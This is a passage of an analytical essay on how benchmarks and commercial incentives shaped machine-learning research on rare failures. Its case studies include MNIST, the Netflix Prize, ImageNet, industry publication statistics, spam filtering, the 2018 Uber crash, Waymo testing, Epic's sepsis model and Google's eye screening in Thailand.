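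Benchmarks probably leave rejection out partly because it makes systems harder to rank. Suppose system A rejects 49% of checks and misreads 1%, while system B rejects 20% and misreads 3%. By Chow's measure, the average cost per check is 0.01 + 0.49d for A and 0.03 + 0.20d for B, where d is the cost of a rejection relative to a misread. A is cheaper if d is below about 0.07 and B is cheaper if it is above, so two banks with different labour costs could rightly disagree about which is better. The makers of a benchmark could choose one value of d for everyone, or compare rejections at a fixed error rate as LeCun's group did, but they don't have to make that choice if they use a plain error rate.

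According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, or 13 errors in 10,000 digits, and researchers regard it as essentially solved. A bank can't learn from this figure how the same program would handle a smudge or a letter. A program that can only answer with a digit will label either one as a digit.

### The Netflix Prize and ImageNet

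Netflix was still renting out DVDs by post in October 2006, when it offered a million dollars to any team that could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It released 100 million ratings by about 480,000 customers and scored entries by their root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √[(1/m) Σ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)²]

Here r̂ᵢ is a predicted rating, rᵢ is the number of stars the customer gave, and m is the number of ratings in the test. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones, but an error of a given size counts the same for every customer and film.

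About 40,000 teams entered the Netflix competition. A team led by AT&T researchers reached the target in June 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize but never used the winning system because, as Orr and Kang explain, its engineers decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of deploying it. Netflix had also started streaming by then, so it could see what people watched and whether they finished it, which had become more useful to predict than star ratings. The prize helped make public rankings popular, but it is weak evidence about dangerous failures because a bad film recommendation does little harm.

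ImageNet was a university project, led by Fei-Fei Li, that aimed to include many more images and categories than earlier datasets. The team took photographs from the website Flickr and used about 49,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check the labels. Koch and Peterson say that using Mechanical Turk let the academics pay workers less than the minimum wage, and that they could not have afforded the project otherwise.

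The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Its main task used 1,000 categories, of which 118 were dog breeds and three were kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Hardt and Recht attribute the many dog breeds to vision researchers' interest at the time in telling similar things apart. Technical difficulty guided the choice, and the harm a mistake might cause once a system was in use played no obvious part.

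In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by more than ten percentage points. Its design was close to one LeCun published in 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000, and its creators trained it on graphics chips made for video games. Most of the field soon turned to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

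Koch and Peterson think that benchmarks made AI research very productive but eventually left it with one main method. They argue that benchmarks reward accuracy but not other qualities scientists value, such as being explainable or needing little data. As leading conferences came to expect record scores, the safest career plan was to make small improvements to the current best method. After 2012 that method was deep learning, and the surest way to improve it was to add data and computing power. Google and Facebook had more of both than any university, so influence passed to companies that had little reason to fund riskier ideas.

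Koch and Peterson's statistical evidence is a count of 90,000 papers that 14 leading conferences published between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while work on the other methods they tracked stayed flat. This fits their argument, but the counts would look much the same if researchers had simply moved to the method that worked best. The timing also suggests that benchmarks were not enough on their own. DARPA's contests began in 1987, and by Koch and Peterson's own account several rival methods flourished for the next 25 years. They attribute this to limited data and computing power, and to reviewers and theorists who still cared about more than accuracy.

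Benchmarks also helped overturn the prevailing view at least twice, in speech recognition in the 1980s and in computer vision in 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and says its acceptance might have taken many more years without benchmarks such as ImageNet. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). Some of them said that DARPA began to insist on yearly measurements after 2001, and regretted that ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks, lacked funding. Both accounts can be true, because benchmarks help unpopular methods that already score well but hurt those that need another ten years of work.

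Thousands of researchers tuned their systems against the same test data, so the rising scores may not have been real. If researchers choose k models in advance and test them on n examples, the measured error rates should all be within roughly √(log k / n) of the true ones. If they design each model after seeing how the earlier ones scored, the gap can grow to roughly √(k / n) in the worst case. With 10,000 models and 10,000 test examples, and ignoring constant factors, the first gap is about 3 percentage points and the second is 100, which would make the scores worthless.

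Hardt and Recht describe studies in which researchers made new test sets for ImageNet and another image benchmark by following the original procedures. Every model did worse on the new images, but those that scored higher on the old test generally scored higher on the new one too. So the competition did produce better image classifiers. But because their scores fell even on data gathered in almost the same way, such systems may do poorly on data that really are different.

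Benchmarks have also contributed to useful science. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite the protein-structure predictions that won a Nobel Prize in 2024, whose quality a long-running prediction contest had made clear. Koch and Peterson don't claim that a field less constrained by benchmarks would have done better, and say that the question has no answer.

Their argument is mainly about neglected methods. It extends to neglected failures only if researchers get little credit for making a system safer on rare inputs because the average hardly moves. The two versions of LeNet-4 are a small example of how that can happen. But interviews by Gururaja and colleagues suggest that the neglect may be temporary. Their interviewees described a cycle in which a new method brings a rush of papers that raise scores, followed by more work on the method's flaws, such as bias, once the easy gains run out. If that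 is right, benchmarks delay the study of failures more than they prevent it. The delay could still be long if companies can keep raising scores by building larger models.

### How commercial was this history?

Commerce influenced the choice of tasks more than the choice of score. Companies and DARPA both wanted machines that could read handwriting and understand speech. The habit of ranking systems by one average score came mostly from DARPA, which had to account for its grants, and from academics who wanted comparable results. Netflix is the clearest case of a company setting up a contest for its own product, but its contest came almost twenty years after DARPA's.

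This is evidence against the simplest commercial explanation, that companies taught researchers to overlook costly errors. AT&T's researchers paid close attention to such errors when they built a product for banks, but left them out when they gave other researchers a free dataset. There are signs of the same split today. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them for *More than Marketing?* (2024). Academics generally thought public benchmarks were a suitable measure of research progress, while people who worked on products often found them inadequate for real decisions.

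Many companies, however, do not bear the cost of their systems' errors, as a bank does when its system misreads a check. Companies can also sustain the habit of measuring progress by test-set accuracy, even though they did not start it. A record score is good advertising even if the company's own engineers would not rely on it, and since 2012 companies have had far more of the data and computing power needed to set records.

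## How much of the research agenda does industry set?

Companies take part in a large share of machine learning research, and their papers are cited more than most. It is harder to establish whether they also decide what everyone else studies. Counts of authors, funders, values and topics leave little doubt that industry is prominent, but they don't show that companies ignore dangerous failures while universities study them.

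### How many papers involve a company?

Published answers range from about a tenth to about four-fifths:

- 9% of papers at ten top conferences in 2022 named a company among their funders, as Gnewuch found from a database of acknowledgements.
- Almost 20% of AI preprints in early 2020 had an author from one of the 15 most active companies, according to Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*
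- 38% of papers at ten top conferences in 2020 had at least one author from industry, up from 22% in 2000. These figures appear in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a follow-up to an article that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in 2023.
- 55% of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2018 and 2019 had a company author, and 79% had either a company author or company funding. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, put the same shares at 24% and 45% ten years earlier.

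Estimates differ mainly because researchers counted different things. Counting funding acknowledgements gives a low figure, because company employees need not acknowledge their salaries, and counting only highly cited papers gives a high one. Birhane and colleagues mention an earlier count of all 2019 papers at the same two conferences, which found that 30% of those at ICML and 35% of those at NeurIPS had a company author.

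A paper with ties to a company usually has ties to a university as well. Of the 2018 and 2019 papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, 81% had a university tie, so at least 60% must have had both. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) covers 10,772 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and the computer vision conference CVPR between 2015 and 2019. The share of papers by companies alone stayed level over that period, while the share of joint papers rose by 3.6 percentage points a year and the share by academics alone fell by 2.9. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports far more joint work than there was around 2010.

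Industry's presence at these conferences therefore grew mostly through collaboration, which makes its influence hard to judge from author lists. A company may have chosen the topic and recruited a university group, or a doctoral student may have brought an existing project to a summer internship, and both papers would be counted the same way.

Funding doesn't clearly show industry's influence on research either. The MIT project behind the Brookings article lists Accenture, Microsoft and IBM among its funders. The article would therefore have corporate ties under Birhane and colleagues' criteria, even though it warns about corporate power.

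Sorting authors into companies and universities also requires rough decisions. Hagendorff and Meding searched each paper's header for 34 names that they treated as industry. Their list included the Vector Institute, a Canadian non-profit, and Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, but not OpenAI. Their search missed professors who also worked for a company but listed only their university. They found a company named in the acknowledgements of 15% to 20% of purely academic papers, though some authors may only have been thanking a colleague there for comments. Only three of the 10,772 papers contained a conflict-of-interest statement.

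The choice of which papers to count can also change how companies rank. Klinger and colleagues found that Google posted more AI preprints than any other company. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, which covers a selection of conferences, ranks Google seventh with 57 papers, behind Alibaba with 544.

### Computing power, people and records

MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary of the *Science* article from the MIT centre where two of its authors worked, names three ingredients that companies increasingly control: computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. Brookings gives numbers for the results:

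| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI doctorate holders going to industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which industry had the leading model, alone or with a university | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

The image-recognition models that companies built in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. In Canada, academics' requests for graphics chips on the national research platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of them.

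These figures are better evidence of influence than a count of papers because they show what academics can't do without help. A university group that can't train a large model has to study a smaller one or one that a company has released. If a failure appears only in the largest models, the companies that own them in effect decide who can examine it. Similarly, according to the Brookings article, academics can't trace bias to its source without access to the system or a comparable model of their own.

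Outsiders can still find serious failures in products they didn't build. In a 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, exposed racial and gender bias in commercial face recognition by testing the products from outside.

The benchmark figures show who got the top scores, but not who decided what to test. Companies overtook universities on ImageNet, for example, but academics had chosen its categories. Companies might have more influence over which failures get studied if they created new benchmarks, or if they made existing ones too expensive for anyone else to compete on.

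### What do influential papers value?

To find out what researchers present as good work, Birhane and colleagues read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They marked every sentence that treated a quality as desirable and identified 59 such qualities.

In a study of 100 machine learning papers, Birhane and colleagues found that the most common value was performance, in 96% of them, followed by generalization in 89%. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) gives 87% for performance, a figure taken from a 2021 version of the study. The 100 papers consistently measured performance as the average number of correct answers, weighting every case equally. Birhane and colleagues found no discussion of any other weighting.

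Of the 100 papers, 98 did not mention any possible negative effect of the work, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it. The 98 included papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces. Only 4% of papers made a rigorous case that the research met a societal need, and 68% mentioned no such need. The researchers skipped the sections on experiments, so a paper that analysed its own errors there could still be among the 98.

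The older papers make it difficult to connect these results with the rise in corporate ties. In 2008 and 2009, 55% of the papers had no corporate tie, and at most two of those could have mentioned harm, so researchers without a company author or company money were leaving it out too. Papers with and without corporate ties also cannot have differed much over performance, since nearly every paper expressed it as a value. Birhane and colleagues say only that the corporate presence is consistent with the values they found, and cite other writers for the claim that one caused the other.

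Their results on efficiency fit the commercial explanation a little better. Efficiency was a value in 84% of papers, but only 15% of those valued needing few resources. Most authors who praised an efficient method wanted to train larger models or use more data, which suits whoever has the most computing power. But academics may want larger models for their own reasons, and a method that scales up can also save a small laboratory money.

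All 100 papers were also very highly cited, so the study can show what the field rewarded, but it would miss a researcher who worked on rare failures and attracted few citations.

### Do companies study a narrower range of topics?

Klinger and colleagues looked for differences in subject matter across a much larger collection. They started from 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used a program to group the words in the abstracts into topics. After removing topics too general to be useful, they had about 560.

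They measured diversity in several ways. One, the Rao-Stirling index, takes account of how evenly the work is spread and how different the topics are:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of work on two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over every pair. Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose a laboratory splits its work equally between recognising objects and tracking them in video, and the distance between those topics is 0.2. Its score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If it replaced tracking with medical ethics, which is 0.9 from object recognition, the score would rise to 0.225.

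Klinger and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. The difference was much less certain when the researchers compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for the number of papers each had written. Of their 18 estimates, which used different measures and models, 15 suggested that companies' research was less diverse, but only five were statistically significant at the 5% level.

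One possible explanation is that companies study similar topics. Each may cover about as many topics as a university with comparable output, but if Google, Microsoft and Facebook all work on the same ones, their combined papers will look narrow. That would matter for neglected failures, because a problem that no company needs to solve would be missing from all their research.

MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the organisations with the least diverse research, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single institutions were imprecise. The four were also among the universities that collaborated most with companies. Companies may have drawn them towards commercial topics, or the best-known university and company laboratories may have pursued the method that was working best.

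The topics companies publish on only partly match what they sell. Companies published relatively more on advertising, recommendations and graphics chips, and academics relatively more on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics, roughly as we would expect if commercial incentives shaped the choice of topics. But academics also published relatively more on self-driving vehicles, a product that can clearly fail in rare but serious ways, while companies published relatively more on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a system fail. Companies may have done more work on driving than they published. Their interest in adversarial examples is harder to explain if they neglect failures that hardly affect average accuracy.

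### Did companies lead on adversarial inputs?

Hagendorff and Meding provide more evidence of that interest. They counted papers containing the words "adversarial" or "reinforcement". They included "reinforcement" because reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, was becoming popular. The share of papers containing either word was 11.5 percentage points higher for companies than for universities, and academics seemed to be about two years behind.

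Part of that lead comes from papers unrelated to failures, because the word "adversarial" also appears in "generative adversarial networks", a popular way of making realistic images by training two networks against each other. A paper on generating better pictures of faces would count the same as one on fooling a face-recognition system. The topic in Klinger and colleagues' analysis is more specific, since its typical terms include "adversarial attacks" and "adversarial perturbations". Together, the two results make it likely that companies gave unusual attention to at least one kind of rare input.

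Hagendorff and Meding also tested whether companies avoid social questions. They searched company and academic papers for terms related to AI safety, fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy, anonymity, security, ethics and explainability. The shares of papers using these terms differed by 3.1 percentage points, a barely significant gap, and the researchers concluded that academics could not claim ethical superiority.

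Hagendorff and Meding's result and Klinger and colleagues' finding that companies wrote relatively little about law and ethics can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Companies have commercial reasons to work on privacy and security, and papers on those topics could offset a shortage of ethics papers in Hagendorff and Meding's count. Hagendorff and Meding also included bibliographies in the text they searched, so a technical paper could count as socially aware because it cited a paper with "privacy" in the title. Their result is good evidence that companies weren't generally silent on social issues, but it can't show that companies gave each problem the same attention. Counts of safety papers by topic, such as the one by Strauss and colleagues, show larger differences on misinformation.

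### What do citations say about influence?

Companies could set the agenda without writing most of the papers if other researchers followed their lead. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers. The ratio was still about two to one after they allowed for the year, the topic and the number of institutions involved. Gnewuch found a similar pattern for funding between 2018 and 2022. The median paper had 86 citations if a company had funded it, 44 if only public or non-profit bodies had, and 10 if it named no funder. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* cites another study in which papers from industrial teams were more likely to be highly cited and proposed more record-setting models.

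Some of these citations reflect influence over research, but many could have other causes. Researchers cite the paper on PyTorch because they used it, as software that Meta created for building neural networks. Companies also hire already successful academics, whose papers might have attracted many citations anyway. Even a citation to an idea doesn't show that the idea changed what anybody chose to study. An academic who would have worked on image recognition regardless will still cite the best recent method, which often comes from a company.

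Gnewuch's most striking comparison is less reliable than the medians. Gnewuch reports that 12% of company-funded papers have a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, a measure that favours small groups. A group's h-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each.

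Dividing a group's h-index by its number of papers can favor smaller groups. Suppose that in two groups the share of papers with at least c citations is 1/c. In a group of 100 papers, ten have at least ten citations, so the h-index is 10, or 10% of the number of papers. In a group of 10,000, a hundred have at least a hundred citations, so the h-index is 100, or 1%. The smaller group scores ten times higher although the papers are equally well cited. Company-funded papers were the smallest group in the study, at 4,801, compared with 25,190 papers with other funding.

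Gnewuch also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and takes this to mean that funding type explains 13.3% of the variation in citations. The share explained is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

The evidence that company-funded research is closed to outside ideas is weak as well. Gnewuch compared the share of company-funded papers' citations that went to other company-funded papers with the average share across all three funding groups. The difference was only two percentage points, and the other two groups favoured their own papers more strongly. Company-funded papers also cited only a slightly narrower range of fields. Their ten most cited fields received 77% of their citations, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for those with none.

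The share of papers with company funding also fell at the end of the period, from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Companies may have been losing interest in conferences more than in research, since they can now announce a major model on their own websites and still attract attention. NeurIPS was missing from the database, so the study can't show whether the share fell there too.

### Topics are not failure modes

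The categories in these studies are too broad to show which failures researchers chose to study. One paper on self-driving cars might report a small gain in the average accuracy of detecting other vehicles, while another examines why a car fails to detect a child who runs out from behind a parked van at night. A program that groups papers by the words in their abstracts would probably put both under driving. A keyword search can instead be too narrow. Hagendorff and Meding's count of social questions could miss a paper on how well medical software works with a new make of scanner if the paper used none of their search terms.

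Researchers could better estimate industry's influence by reading a sample of papers and recording which failure each one studied, whether it reported an average or results for particular groups of inputs, and who would be harmed by an error. Comparing companies with universities in this way would still not show whether companies had changed anyone's choices. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies or start working with companies. If people regularly dropped work on rare failures after such a move, and similar colleagues who stayed did not, the employer would be a plausible cause. Some of those who moved might already have been losing interest in rare failures, so it would help to know what they worked on in the years before they left.

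## Why do some products draw research to rare failures and others not?

AT&T's researchers took costly errors seriously when they built a check reader for banks, and companies later published relatively more than universities on adversarial examples. Commercial incentives evidently don't always draw research away from rare failures. Much depends on what a company stands to lose from a failure and whether anyone finds out.

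### An illustrative model

Suppose a company's yearly return V from studying a failure is:

V = n × h × s × t × r − k

- n is the number of times the failure happens in a year.
- h is the harm each failure does, in dollars, whoever suffers it.
- s is the company's share of that harm when people know its product was responsible.
- t is the share of failures that people trace to the product.
- r is the share of failures that the research would prevent.
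- k is the yearly cost of the research.

This is only an illustration. Companies rarely know these quantities, and some of their staff care about harm whether or not preventing it pays.

Suppose a company sells software for running factory boilers. One kind of software failure ruins the boiler, and the company's contracts require it to pay half the damage. Another sends smoke over the neighbourhood, and the company pays 5% of the damage in occasional settlements. Each kind happens 20 times a year and does $1 million of damage each time, and a $1 million research project would halve either one.

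| | Ruined boiler | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm per year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Company's share when traced | 50% | 5% |
| Share of failures traced | 50% | 50% |
| Cost to the company per year | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Company's saving from the research | $2.5 million | $0.25 million |
| Company's return after paying for the research | $1.5 million | −$0.75 million |

Either project would leave society as a whole $9 million better off, but only the boiler project would save the company more than it costs, and that depends on people tracing the failures to the software. If they traced only 10% of the ruined boilers to it, the company would save $0.5 million and lose money on the research.

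The company's share s can exceed 100%, because a company may lose more than the victims do if customers leave or a regulator stops the product. Research can also raise t, because a failure is easier for a court or a journalist to trace once engineers have documented it. A company that would have to pay for a failure may therefore prefer not to look for it.

### Advertising and recommendation

Suppose a website shows a billion advertisements a day, and 1% of them get a click worth 50 cents. A change that raises clicks by 1% earns another $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. One badly chosen advertisement loses the company 50 cents at most. The company also logs every click, so it can measure a tiny improvement within days.

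An advertising company's income depends almost entirely on its model's average score, so it would be hard to justify having an engineer spend a year on the worst one in a million advertisements.

The same calculation leaves out harm that clicks don't measure. If a video service recommends extreme diet videos to a teenager with an eating disorder, who then watches them, the log records each view as a success. The family would struggle to trace the harm to the recommendations. Research that raised the average number of views could even make this failure more common.

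### Spam filtering

Spam filters also make enormous numbers of low-stakes decisions, but spammers are trying to get past them. A spammer who finds a message that gets through will send it to millions of people, so a rare failure can become common within hours. Users see the spam in their inboxes and complain. A company that filters email therefore has good reason to study inputs that hardly appeared in last month's data.

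This problem led to early academic work on adversarial classification, the study of classifiers whose inputs come from someone trying to defeat them. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that almost all data-mining methods assumed that the data would stay the same whatever the classifier did. They treated filtering as a game instead:

1. An ordinary filter learns which words are more common in spam and which are more common in genuine mail, and adds up the evidence from each word in a message.
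2. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that would get a message past this filter, such as adding "meeting" and "attached" to an advertisement for pills. The spammer makes them only if they cost less than getting the message through is worth.
3. The new filter works out which messages a spammer could have disguised in this way, and treats them with more suspicion.

The designer can also set a different cost for each kind of error, because losing a job offer is worse than receiving an advertisement. In experiments, the new filter did much better than a standard one against a spammer who adapted. The method assumed that each side knew the other's costs and methods, but real spammers and filter designers don't know these things.

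Spam shows that a commercial product can turn research towards hostile inputs, but commerce was not the only influence. Dalvi and colleagues worked at the University of Washington. Besides fraud detection, they listed surveillance and counter-terrorism as uses for their method, where governments faced hostile inputs just as email companies did.

Users see the spam that a filter lets through, but they may never learn about a genuine message that it deleted. Even where spammers keep researchers busy, complaints will therefore tend to overrepresent missed spam, the less harmful error.

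### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed what happened from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

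- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The car's radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 1.5 seconds:** The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each change the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane.
- **1.2 seconds:** The software predicted that she would be in the car's path and began a one-second pause, during which it suppressed braking.
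- **0.2 seconds:** The pause ended. The car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently.
- **0.02 seconds:** The human operator took the wheel. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable, since sudden braking can cause a crash, but the pause reduced a frequent problem by making a rare error more dangerous. The car travelled about 60 feet during the pause. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, yet the software gave no warning when the pause began.

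Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, so a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk was not a rare input. The company had trained the operators with motorised dummies. The software could predict that someone would cross in the middle of a block only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. The failure caused harm only when the operator missed the pedestrian too. This time she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme.

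The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. The company had no dedicated safety manager. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

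Few people outside Uber could have seen the danger. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the company's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves before the fatal crash, most of them minor. Arizona officials had collected no safety information from companies testing such cars.

Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the day after the death, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. Uber closed its Tempe centre, which had employed 254 operators, and did not resume road tests anywhere until December. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, Uber's tests were still confined to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. Uber sold the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020. The crash was probably not the only reason,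 since the division was also expensive to run.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. These changes took less than a year, which suggests that technical difficulty wasn't the main reason Uber hadn't made them earlier. The engineers did have an easier job after the crash, because they knew which of many possible weaknesses to fix first.

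The case also exposes a weakness in the model. Uber already risked losing its whole programme before the crash, but that risk did not make the company careful enough. A large possible loss influences research only if managers believe it could happen, and a record of minor collisions may have reassured Uber's managers.

### How Waymo tests for rare events

Fatal crashes are too rare for Waymo to learn by waiting for its own. One alternative is to study human drivers' crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then simulated each crash with Waymo's software driving one of the vehicles.

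No collision occurred in any of the 52 simulations in which the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash. When it replaced the driver who had to react, it avoided 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the car from behind, as in the original crash.

This is a clear case of a company spending money on inputs that would hardly change its average performance. The first group of results is less impressive than it looks, though, because many such crashes are caused by speeding or drunk driving, and software that obeys the speed limit would avoid them without having to handle an emergency. A collection of crashes by human drivers also can't include mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

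Waymo's choice of equipment is consistent with this. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that a car needs several kinds of sensor, not just cameras. The extra sensors make each car more expensive, and they are most useful in conditions where cameras fail, such as darkness or glare.

Self-driving cars still fail on real streets in ways that nobody tested for. By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept encountering situations for which they had "no script". Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, notes that in some cases a software update did not solve a known problem.

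Growth makes these failures more visible even when the cars improve. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. A company that drives four times as far and cuts its crash rate by a quarter still has three times as many crashes. Journalists and regulators respond to the total as well as the rate, so an expanding company has to keep reducing its crash rate to avoid more scrutiny.

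Strong incentives to study rare failures don't necessarily produce public research on them, which may be why self-driving vehicles were the subject of a larger share of academic papers than of company papers.

### Epic's sepsis alerts

Unlike a car hitting somebody, a failed medical prediction can go unnoticed. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic record system is one of the most widely used in American hospitals, released a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. If the program misses a case, doctors see another very ill patient and have no particular reason to blame the software.

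Finding such errors requires comparing the program's scores with what happened to thousands of patients. Wong, Otles and colleagues did this for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect program 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

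According to Patient Safety Solutions, a website about medical errors, the program issued an alert for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. In every 1,000 stays, that means about 180 alerts, 22 of them for patients with sepsis, while another 44 patients with sepsis got no alert. The program classified about 80% of patients correctly. A program that never issued an alert would have classified 93% correctly but detected no cases of sepsis.

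In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which were too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The program also used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order can look accurate without telling them anything new.

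Some hospitals' results differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside results for the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure. A hospital therefore could not rely on either Michigan's number or Epic's and needed to test the program on its own patients, but hospitals commonly adopted such tools without doing so.

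Missed cases mostly harm patients and false alerts burden hospital staff, while Epic loses little unless customers complain or leave. A hospital is unlikely to replace its whole record system because of one poor alert. In the model's terms, both s and t were small until outside researchers raised t.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, about a year and a half after the Michigan study. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. The timing suggests that outside criticism helped prompt the update, although Epic may have been planning one anyway.

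*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version was better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At an alert level that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

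These results also exclude some of the patients who became ill fastest. The new version does not give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out anyone who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases.

One well-known failure of a sepsis prediction model led to more testing, but slowly and not everywhere. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version of the model, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of the new version were still scarce more than three years after its release.

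### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google found problems with its own medical product before selling it widely. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retina specialists. Google had built a program that detected this damage in photographs of the eye with more than 90% accuracy. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examined what happened when nurses used the program. The researchers watched and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics over eight months.

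Nurses often took the photographs in poor light and screened dozens of patients an hour. The program rejected images below a certain quality to avoid unreliable answers. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease in the photograph. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

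Google's eye-screening program in Thailand could reject images it couldn't judge, just as AT&T's check reader could reject checks. A bank loses money on both errors and rejections. In Thailand, a missed diagnosis could blind a patient and discredit Google, but the burden of a rejection fell on patients who had to travel and miss work. Accuracy measured only on accepted images doesn't include that burden.

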